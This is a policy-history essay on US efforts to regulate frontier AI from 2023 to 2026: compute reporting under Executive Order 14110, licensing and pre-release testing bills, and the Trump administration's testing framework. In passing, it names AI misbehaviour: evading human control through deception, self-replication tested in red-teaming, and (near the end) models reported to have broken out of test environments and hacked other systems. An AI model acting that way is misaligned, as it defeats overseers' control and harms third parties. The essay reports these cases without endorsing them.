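Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen wrote their essay on behalf of Open Philanthropy, whereas the 2023 list was a program officer's personal one. They do not discuss the list. To explain the early years, they quote Muehlhauser's 2020 doubts about whether tighter regulation would help or hurt. They say there is still substantial uncertainty about how policy would change the risks, and that the foundation plans to try several approaches and adapt.

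Open Philanthropy's AI work is sorted under three headings. "Visibility" means knowing what the most advanced systems can do, through evaluations, forecasts and journalism. "Safeguards" covers technical methods and policies to prevent the worst outcomes, and "capacity" means training people and building organizations. Most of the spending on RAND, GovAI and IAPS fits "capacity" at least as well as it fits any idea on the list.

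Berger and Oehlsen repeat several of the 2023 ideas. They want evaluations for dangerous capabilities and research on how much access auditors need, and they warn that problems could go unnoticed without adequate reporting mechanisms. They also value security measures that prevent "unintended proliferation of dangerous AI systems". Muehlhauser justified idea 5 in almost the same words.

The foundation's leaders also went further than Muehlhauser had by naming legislation. They cited the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which had support from both parties, and California's SB 53 as examples of valuable national policy work. Both bills would require large developers to take particular precautions. In 2023 the foundation had attributed all views on policy to Muehlhauser, but here its leaders recommended particular bills. They did not say whether the foundation had funded work on either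 one, and the heading above the examples covers both work it had funded and work it had only found valuable.

The essay doesn't mention licenses for models or computing clusters, chip tracking, security features on chips, export controls on models, emergency shutdown, antitrust or liability. The omission of licenses is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks, because a one-line description of a bill can leave out much of what the bill contains. Other elements are new, or at least more prominent. Berger and Oehlsen include voluntary commitments by companies and research on international institutions. They say they are skeptical of regulation that does little about worst-case risks, and that proposals aimed at smaller harms are often too restrictive. They also think it very important that democracies keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. The essay doesn't endorse the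 subsidies that Muehlhauser had come to doubt by 2023, but Berger and Oehlsen don't express his worry that helping the United States stay ahead might bring dangerous systems sooner.

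## Executive Order 14110: reporting of training runs and computing clusters

On October 30, 2023, about six months after Muehlhauser posted his list, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, a long order on AI that also covered civil rights, jobs and privacy. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the subjects of ideas 3 to 6: large computing clusters, the development of frontier models, security and testing. Muehlhauser had wanted licenses for clusters and models, and binding requirements for security and tests, but the order let companies continue what they were doing as long as they reported it.

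### The legal basis

The lighter duty probably had a legal cause, at least in part. A president can tell agencies how to use the powers that Congress has given them, but Congress had passed no law on frontier models and seemed unlikely to pass one soon. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), the transcript of a hearing on September 19, records Senator Mitt Romney telling the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations, perhaps less. He said it was "just not going to happen" that senators would work out the stages of AI development and draft a bill to cover them.

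Biden required the reports under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make sure that American industry can supply the national defense. The act allows the president to demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, including to study what the country's industry can produce. In a Federal Register notice (2024), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security argued that because makers of aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software already use AI, the government needs to know who is building the most capable models, whether the models work reliably, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. The bureau also wanted to know which models could help an adversary develop weapons.

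These are powers to collect information, and nothing in the passages the bureau cited would let an official forbid a training run. The defense argument is also in tension with Muehlhauser's reasons for tracking. He had hoped to make AI easier to slow down, while the bureau wrote that companies' answers would help the government decide whether it should "stimulate development" of dual-use foundation models, the order's term for the models it covers. A register of training runs is as useful for speeding up AI development as for slowing it down.

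### What companies had to report

In the order, the Biden administration defined a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, weights) that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

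Any company developing such a model, or showing an intent to, had to keep the government informed about three things:

- its current and planned training, including the physical and cyber protections around the training process;
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives. Red-teaming is a structured search for flaws, often by people who play the part of an attacker.

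The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidance for the tests. Until then, companies were to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether the model could find and exploit flaws in software, use software or tools to influence real or virtual events, copy or spread itself, or make it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

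Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* somewhat overstates the order's requirements when it says companies were told to test their models and share the results before release. The interim wording covers tests "that the company has conducted", so a company that had conducted none would have had no results to report. Section 4.2 doesn't tie the reports to a model's release. It also leaves the testing to the developer, whereas Muehlhauser wanted an independent auditor to do some of it.

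The duty to report clusters was broader in one respect, because it applied to any individual or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report its existence, location and total computing power. This amounts to about half of idea 3. Officials would have known where the large clusters were, but they could not have refused permission to build one and would not have tracked chips not yet assembled into clusters.

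Biden relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and a 2015 national emergency over malicious cyber activity to cover foreign customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Providers would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that refused to pass on the same information. The department had 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to make their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records of their names, addresses, means of payment and the IP addresses they logged in from.

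This know-your-customer rule would not have applied to American customers, although an American developer with a large enough model had to report it anyway.

### The thresholds in chips, days and dollars

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duties depended on computing power:

- for models, more than 10^26 operations in training;
- for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, more than 10^23 operations;
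- for clusters, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second.

The first figure is a total and the last is a rate, so dividing them gives a time. A cluster exactly at the line would need

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

to train a model that reaches the model threshold. That assumes every chip runs at its theoretical peak throughout, which never happens. At 40 percent of peak, an assumed but plausible figure, the run takes about 29 days. A biological model at its lower threshold would need only 1,000 seconds at peak, or 17 minutes.

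The reporting threshold for clusters was very high for 2023. Reaching it would have taken about 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips running at peak speed. A developer with a tenth of that capacity did not have to report its cluster, but could have used it to train a model with 10^26 operations in 116 days at peak speed, or in about 290 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

The developer would still have had to report the model. But a register of clusters can expose developers who don't report only if it includes every cluster large enough to train a reportable model, and this one would have missed many. The interim rule for foreign cloud customers had a worse version of the same gap. It applied only if the customer both used more than 10^26 operations to train the model and trained it on a cluster above the size threshold, so a customer could have avoided the rule by renting a smaller cluster for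 longer.

The list's only figure for a model, Muehlhauser's example in idea 1, was the compute that $1 billion could buy in April 2023. Whether that was more or less than the order's 10^26 operations depends on the price of renting chips. At 40 percent of peak, an A100 performs about 4.5 × 10^17 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take some 220 million chip-hours, which would cost $1 billion at about $4.50 each. At any lower price, Muehlhauser's threshold was higher than the order's. At $2 an hour, for instance (a round number for illustration, not a recorded price), $1 billion buys 2.2 × 10^26 operations. The calculation counts only rented chips and leaves out staff and failed experiments. Allowing for these, the two thresholds were probably within a small multiple of each other, and both were above the compute used for nearly every existing model. As late as September 2024, the bureau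 wrote in the Federal Register that the order's minimum threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

### Alstott's six recommendations

Jeff Alstott had proposed the same figure as a witness at the September hearing, six weeks before the order. He was a senior information scientist at RAND and had earlier worked on technology and national security at the White House. In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) gave the senators six recommendations, four about AI and two about gene synthesis (the manufacture of DNA to order). He described them as his own views, not RAND's.

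The table compares his recommendations with the list and the order.

| Subject | Muehlhauser, April 2023 | Alstott, September 2023 | The order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters | Track chips; license clusters | Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips; require adequate cybersecurity | Report clusters above 10^20 operations per second |
| Users of clusters | No proposal | Know-your-customer checks on anyone running a very large computation | Reports and identity checks, for foreign customers only |
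| Training a frontier model | License | Risk assessment before training | Report current and planned training |
| Security | Requirement, during and after training | Requirement, during and after training, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Report the measures in place |
| Testing | Requirement, with some independent evaluation | Independent assessment during training and before release; power to hold back unsafe models | Report red-team results |
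| Sharing safety problems | Incident reports to a regulator; narrow antitrust exemption | Safe harbor for companies and government to share problems | No safe harbor in sections 4.1 to 4.4 |
| Gene synthesis | No proposal | Know-your-customer checks; screening of longer DNA sequences | Screening framework, with a condition on federal research funding |
| Chip security features, export controls on models, emergency shutdown | Proposed | No proposal | None in section 4.2 |

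On licensing, the most demanding measure, Alstott's position was close to Muehlhauser's. His recommendations never used the word "license", but he compared his independent assessment to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. He wanted assessments both before training and before release. If the assessors found a model insufficiently safe, its development and release could be delayed until the developer fixed the problem. Senator Maggie Hassan, who chaired the hearing, asked how to reduce the risk of people evading a model's safeguards. Alstott replied that the government could check certain models and then give "a green light or a red light" on whether they should be released.

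He was much stricter about clusters than the order was. Ten thousand A100s can perform at most about 3 × 10^18 operations per second, roughly a thirtieth of the order's threshold. Ten thousand chips three times as fast would still have reached only a tenth of it.

Alstott wasn't simply repeating the list, since it contained nothing on biology and he made proposals on gene synthesis. RAND was also interested in the subject before the list appeared. Its president, Jason Matheny, spoke to the House intelligence committee about synthetic biology and AI on February 28, nearly seven weeks before Muehlhauser's post (RAND 2023).

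Alstott's evidence on biology was weaker than his written statement suggested. He wrote that existing models could already help non-state actors carry out attacks that would cause pandemics. When Hassan asked about this, Alstott said that researchers were still working out the size of the risk, and that RAND had not finished its experiment comparing teams that planned an attack with and without AI. Another witness, Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought the information barrier was already extremely low. He thought measures such as DNA screening probably deserved higher priority, so one could support Alstott's last two recommendations without sharing his view of chatbots.

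### Did the order capture all six?

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024, that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in the testimony (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He gave no item-by-item comparison, and a footnote only invites the reader to compare the two documents.

The order partly adopted the first recommendation. Owners of large clusters had to report them, but the threshold was far higher than Alstott's, section 4.2 set no cybersecurity standard for the clusters, and the customer checks applied only to foreigners. On the second recommendation, security, the order only required companies to report whatever measures they had chosen to take, so a company with poor security could have complied by describing it accurately.

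Cruz's claim is wrong about the third. Section 4.2 does not require independent assessment or give anyone the power to hold anything back. The nearest provision is in section 4.4, where Biden asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to study which models might help people make weapons of mass destruction. The resulting report was to include recommendations on regulating such models, possibly with mandatory safety evaluations, which Alstott had already recommended.

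The order's sections on AI safety and security, 4.1 to 4.4, also do not create the safe harbor that was Alstott's fourth request, which would protect companies that tell their competitors about a flaw. They set up an advisory board on the use of AI in critical infrastructure, whose subjects included incident response, but an advisory board does not give companies that legal protection.

Cruz was closest to right about biology. The order called for a framework to encourage DNA suppliers to screen their products and customers, and it directed agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy from suppliers that follow the framework. These measures covered much of the fifth and sixth recommendations, but the purchasing requirement applied only to federally funded researchers, and the order left out Alstott's suggested threshold of 50 base pairs (a measure of DNA length).

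Counting generously, the order addressed the subjects of five recommendations and adopted parts of three. Cruz's letter is also wrong about how many companies the order affected. He wrote that officials could now monitor all companies developing, "or even considering developing", an AI model. Two days before his letter, the Commerce Department estimated in the Federal Register that between zero and 15 companies would be affected, all of them large.

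Still, Cruz was right that the order resembled these proposals, though the details of the resemblance are evidence against a large role for the April list. On several points where Alstott and Muehlhauser differed, the order was closer to Alstott: it called for checks on cloud customers, DNA screening, and reports on computing clusters rather than licenses for them. The figure of 10^26 operations appears in his written testimony and in the order, but not on the list. The figure could have come from a common source, or from discussions already under way between RAND and the White House.

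### RAND's part in the drafting

Such discussions did take place, and RAND acknowledges having contributed. How much of the order its staff wrote is less clear.

According to Cruz's letter, which relies here on Politico's reporting, Matheny said days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A spokesperson later said RAND had given initial recommendations for some of the provisions. Politico reported a larger role, saying that RAND's "senior information scientist" (the title Alstott held) and others supplied "substantial" written drafts and worked particularly on section 4.

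In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025), a RAND spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers provided "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it. This fits what Cruz says Matheny acknowledged, if Matheny was speaking for RAND and not about himself. It also fits Politico's version, since expertise can include draft text. Matheny was no longer an official when the order took shape. He had held senior technology posts in the Biden White House, but he left in June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

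It is well established that RAND's staff advised on the order. They probably also drafted parts of section 4, but the evidence for this is a secondhand press report. The contents of the drafts are unknown, and so is who dropped the power to hold back unsafe models. White House officials may have rejected it, or RAND's staff may have left it out because they knew the Defense Production Act would not support it.

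Any influence the April list had on the order is even harder to trace. RAND did have money from Open Philanthropy, but neither Cruz nor RAND's spokesperson says that this money paid for the work. RAND wasn't the only source of such ideas. GovAI, another grantee, had recommended to the White House that large training runs be reported. At the September hearing, Romney listed tests before release and the tracking of powerful chips among the suggestions he had heard. Someone in government who wanted to regulate frontier models in 2023 could have encountered most of the ideas in section 4.2 without meeting anybody from Open Philanthropy.

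### From a survey to a proposed rule

The Commerce Department first sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. It did so on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. Boak (2024) reported the new duty three days later in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*. The survey collected information once, whereas the order called for reports "on an ongoing basis".

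On September 11, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system. Every quarter, any American person or organization, or anyone located in the United States, would have to email the bureau if they had started a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above the reporting threshold, or planned to within six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would cover plans up to October 15. The bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. After its last reportable activity, a company would have to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

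The questions would have covered the order's three subjects and a fourth, "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The Federal Register notice attributes all four to section 4.2, but the order lists only three. The fourth would have given officials considerable freedom in what they asked.

The bureau also changed the definition of a cluster. It no longer required the machines to be in a single data center, so a developer could not avoid reporting by spreading them over several sites. It also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower links. The threshold stayed at 10^20 operations per second, so clusters below it would still have been exempt. For training runs, the bureau counted later stages such as fine-tuning as well as the initial training. Biological models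 were to have a separate survey.

The reporting burden on companies looks modest. The bureau expected new respondents to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on their reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15 of them. It promised to keep the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires, and asked for advice on storing the information, which it regarded as extremely sensitive. A file listing where the largest clusters are and how each company guards its weights would greatly help a thief, so the security of the reporting system mattered almost as much as the companies' own security.

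### Repeal, and what was left

The bureau accepted comments until October 11, 2024, and the rule apparently never got past the proposal stage. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, according to Platformer, he signed a new order titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The order on which the quarterly reporting system was based was therefore gone before reporting began, and the government kept at most the information companies had given it in the survey.

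The DNA screening policy seems to have lasted a few months longer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to the funding requirement under Biden's order. Trump overrode that requirement with another executive order in mid-2025, and the article describes the way forward as uncertain. The screening policy was the part of Biden's order closest to what Alstott had recommended, and Muehlhauser's list included nothing like it.

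The threshold for models did better, because California's legislature used the same 10^26 operations in SB 53 in 2025.

Concern about foreign customers who rent American computing power also continued after the order was revoked. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule in November 2026 on the use of advanced American chips through data centers in third countries. Under Biden's provision, the government would have learned which foreigners were training large models, while the new rule is meant to stop customers from getting around the export controls on chips. The administration that issued it had also revoked the order, and the controls it supports predate both the order and the list.

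By May 2026, the Trump administration was moving back toward evaluating frontier models. Fortune (2026) attributes the shift more to immediate national security risks, such as cyberwarfare, than to the existential dangers that had concerned Biden's officials. The Commerce Department was to have collected all the reports under section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110. According to the Brennan Center, Trump's 2026 executive order gives it only a consultative role in developing the classified tests.

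## Licensing and testing before release: federal proposals from 2023 to 2026

Biden's order made companies tell the government about their most capable models but did not let the government stop them. Muehlhauser had wanted licenses for frontier models (idea 4) and mandatory safety tests (idea 6), both of which depended mainly on Congress. Members of both parties have published proposals of this kind since September 2023, but none was law as of December 4, 2026. An administration that had promised not to create a federal license produced the closest thing to a working one.

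### What a license involves

In arguments about AI, people often use "licensing" for several weaker arrangements. Registration requires a developer to tell the government that it exists, or that it has a certain model, but lets it continue its work. Reporting requires the developer to give more detail, and to do so repeatedly. In voluntary testing, officials examine a model if the developer lets them. Mandatory testing removes that choice, but the developer can still release a model that does badly unless the law attaches a consequence to the result. Licensing makes an activity illegal until an official approves it, so it remains illegal if the official does nothing.

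An agency that issues licenses therefore needs a threshold, a standard, a deadline and an appeal.

The threshold, usually set in training compute, determines who has to apply for a license. Like Heim and Koessler, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends using compute only as a first screen. It adds that the regulator should be able to update the criteria. Because a model's capabilities can be tested only after it is trained, such a test can determine who needs a license to release a model but not who needs one to develop it.

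The standard sets out what an applicant has to show. Without one, the agency can refuse a license for any reason, and a court has nothing to check the refusal against. CSET, the Georgetown center, similarly wrote of the first Senate proposal that the government would need to define the key elements of a license before it could properly license AI developers. The standard is probably the hardest of the four requirements to meet, because there is no agreed test for whether a model is safe.

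A review deadline needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses it. An understaffed agency would let every model through if silence counted as approval, or block every model if it counted as refusal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to test before release would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing AI models, had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

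An appeal lets a court or another body overrule the agency, and the Constitution may require one. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it lacked safeguards such as a short, fixed deadline for decisions and a prompt court ruling. It is unclear whether model weights are speech, as films are. Vagle argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) that any license for weights should come with First Amendment protections either way.

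### From a license to a test, 2023 to 2025

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the first of the proposals on September 8, 2023, less than five months after Muehlhauser's list. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body first among their goals. DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) quotes the loosely worded requirement, under which companies would need a license to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

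The framework was broader than later proposals that used a threshold of 10^26 operations, because GPT-4, like virtually every model of the time, had almost certainly taken fewer to train. It was also closer to idea 4, because the license covered development. License holders would have had to manage their risks and submit to audits, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), but the senators left the standard, the deadline and any appeal for a later bill. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, but the license never became one.

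Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the senators' subcommittee for a licensing agency in May 2023, so their idea of licensing need not have come from Muehlhauser's post. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful models in that period.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework for licensing advanced AI models. Seven months earlier, Romney had told a hearing that senators were not going to draft a bill around stages of AI development. The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or meant for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Developers would notify the government before training and obtain a license before release. The regulator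 could consider only whether a model had adequate safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Licenses would come in tiers, so that a low-risk model might qualify for open release and a riskier one only for release to vetted customers. The senators did not decide whether the regulator should be an existing agency, a new one or a coordinating body.

They settled that question in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which Romney introduced on December 19, 2024, with the same three senators and Maggie Hassan. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Seeks to Create AI Safety Review Office in Commerce*, the senators based the bill on their framework. It would have set up an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an under secretary nominated by the White House, to guard against extreme risks. This is one of the two bills that Berger and Oehlsen later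 praised on the foundation's behalf. Romney and Hassan had both been at the hearing where Alstott called for independent assessments, so his testimony is more likely than the April list to have influenced the bill. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, where it died when that Congress ended fifteen days later. Romney retired at the same time.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, but the regulator is the Department of Energy, which would have 90 days to set up a testing program. Every developer above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and training details. Anyone who failed to comply, or released a model without complying, would be fined at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

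The office of Sen. Josh Hawley, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), presented the bill as a way to get product information to the department before release. That description is accurate and shows how far the two senators had moved from a license. The bill bans release by developers who refuse to take part or withhold information, but it doesn't make release depend on the test results. If the department's testers found that a model gives serious help to weapon makers, they could say so in their formal report to the developer, but the bill would give them no power to keep the model off the market.

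The bill might still unintentionally let the department delay releases. It does not define what it means to "participate", so a developer that released its model before a test was finished might be breaking the law. If so, the department could hold up a model without finding anything wrong with it, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. The bill also has no appeal procedure.

The senators wanted evidence before creating a permanent system of oversight. The department would have to recommend one within 360 days, covering licensing requirements (close to idea 4) and continuous monitoring of AI hardware (close to idea 3). It would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. The tests would cover risks ranging from AI systems that escape human control to a "significant erosion" of civil liberties, competition and healthy labor markets, though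 it is hard to see how anyone could test a single model for its effect on labor markets. The tests would be classified, but the bill has no rules on how the department should guard the weights it collects, and a store of leading American models would be an obvious target for thieves.

The bill went to the same Commerce Committee. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that in September 2026 its two sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, presumably this one.

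### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Meanwhile the White House had acted without Congress. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the administration began to prepare an executive order. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the event because he disliked the text. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, he told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. BGR Group, a lobbying firm, compared the May draft with the final text in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable changes. The final order offers the government up to 30 days with a model, down from up to 90 in the draft, which some in the industry had wanted to cut to 14. It also adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies consult.

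Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public may wait longer for the model.

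The order has a secret threshold and a time limit. It has no standard for passing and no appeal, because formally nobody can fail. A clause in section 3 states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The framework is also much narrower than idea 6, because only hacking ability determines which models it covers. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not be covered.

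### Does it work as a license?

Writers of quite different politics soon concluded that the framework was voluntary in name only, citing mostly events from June. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. On June 26 OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Altman wrote that the company had planned an open launch and called the change "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch by July 8.

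The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's announcement, calls the result a de facto involuntary system of licensing or preapproval. The foundation is the think tank on the political right that had received an exit grant from Open Philanthropy. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, makes the same case from the left. Conner concedes that no single step created a license, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public gets them.

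The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published on the legal site Lawfare, asked which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials were still withholding the framework.

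Conner's argument is stronger on the treatment of GPT-5.6 than on the order itself. He says the export controls contradict the clause against licensing, but that clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers, one of which the Commerce Department used. The framework also did not exist in June, so Anthropic cannot have been punished for breaking it. The events do show that a company had good reason to treat a request as an order. Two weeks after a rival lost access to the market for its best products, OpenAI gave up its planned launch. Nobody outside OpenAI can be sure that one event caused the other, but it would be surprising if the company's lawyers had ignored what happened to its rival.

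This arrangement is in some ways worse for a developer than a license, because the developer can't prepare for a test whose standard it doesn't know and can't easily appeal a request it formally accepted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* makes this complaint about the action against Anthropic, calling it the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as a continuation of Trump's habit of governing through broad executive discretion, whereas others had welcomed it as a turn toward responsible regulation.

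Conner also worries about favoritism. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not its Democratic counterpart, or hold back one company's model while a competitor's went on sale. He doesn't claim that either has happened. He accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but he wants Congress to require disclosure and court review, and perhaps give itself a veto. Much of his argument therefore supports a proper licensing law, with the standard and the right of appeal that the framework lacks.

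### The September accord and its auditors

On September 29, 2026, companies and the president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that an executive order of the same day told agencies to use the term for all AI.

The accord produced the federal government's first deadline for outside auditors. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the auditors may have to start work before the standards exist.

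Muehlhauser had also wanted independent auditors, but as part of a binding requirement. An auditor working under a voluntary commitment may find serious problems, and publicity or White House pressure may then make the company fix them, but the auditor has no legal power to block a model's release.

### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

In the House, the work on compulsory audits began with the Great American AI Act, a draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. Its most disputed feature was that it would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, this applied to laws that specifically regulate model development, and the draft's federal testing program was voluntary. Bullock, in *Congress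 Should Do Something* (2026), thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety proposed so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary by an admirer of the earlier draft, notes that going from draft to bill took seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

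The duties in the July bill grow with the size of the developer, as the office of Rep. Trahan explains in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). All frontier developers would have to publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks by the time they deployed it, and report critical safety incidents to an under secretary of commerce. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. Private bodies called independent verification organizations would check the safety work of very large developers. The government would license these organizations, but the models themselves would not need a license. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

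Supporters think private verifiers can adapt faster than a government agency. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organization Fathom argued for a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, a lenient one may attract more customers. The main safeguard is the government's power to license the verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a similar plan, observed that with only about five frontier companies, government testers might be faster and more independent than an industry of private assessors built from scratch.

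The bill had not passed the House by December. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Saxena reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte is still talking to her about it but has not formally joined the new version.

Two stronger texts appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, two weeks after releasing an outline. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the two with Trahan's revised bill. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in force.

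| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards; government can block dangerous models | Government approval before release | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block release |
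| Stage on December 4, 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced the day before | Discussion draft |

Hashim and colleagues describe only MONITOR, of the three, as a full licensing regime. They think it would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does, which is fair to the extent that both require approval. A statute would also put the requirement in public law, where Congress could add the standard and the appeal that Conner finds missing.

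Hashim and colleagues nevertheless rank SAFE AI as the strongest. Evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a company can use a model for its own research months before customers see it. CAISI could also require developers to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, and to keep a specified amount of human oversight, so the government could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

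This comes closer than any earlier federal bill to one of Muehlhauser's priorities, being able to slow AI down during the most dangerous period. However, the list contained no proposal to limit the growth of capabilities, and the sponsors cite more recent reasons. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement from her office, Jacobs refers to models that broke out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems.

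The draft would also hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its biggest weakness may be the timetable. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, government testing would not have become compulsory until mid-2028.

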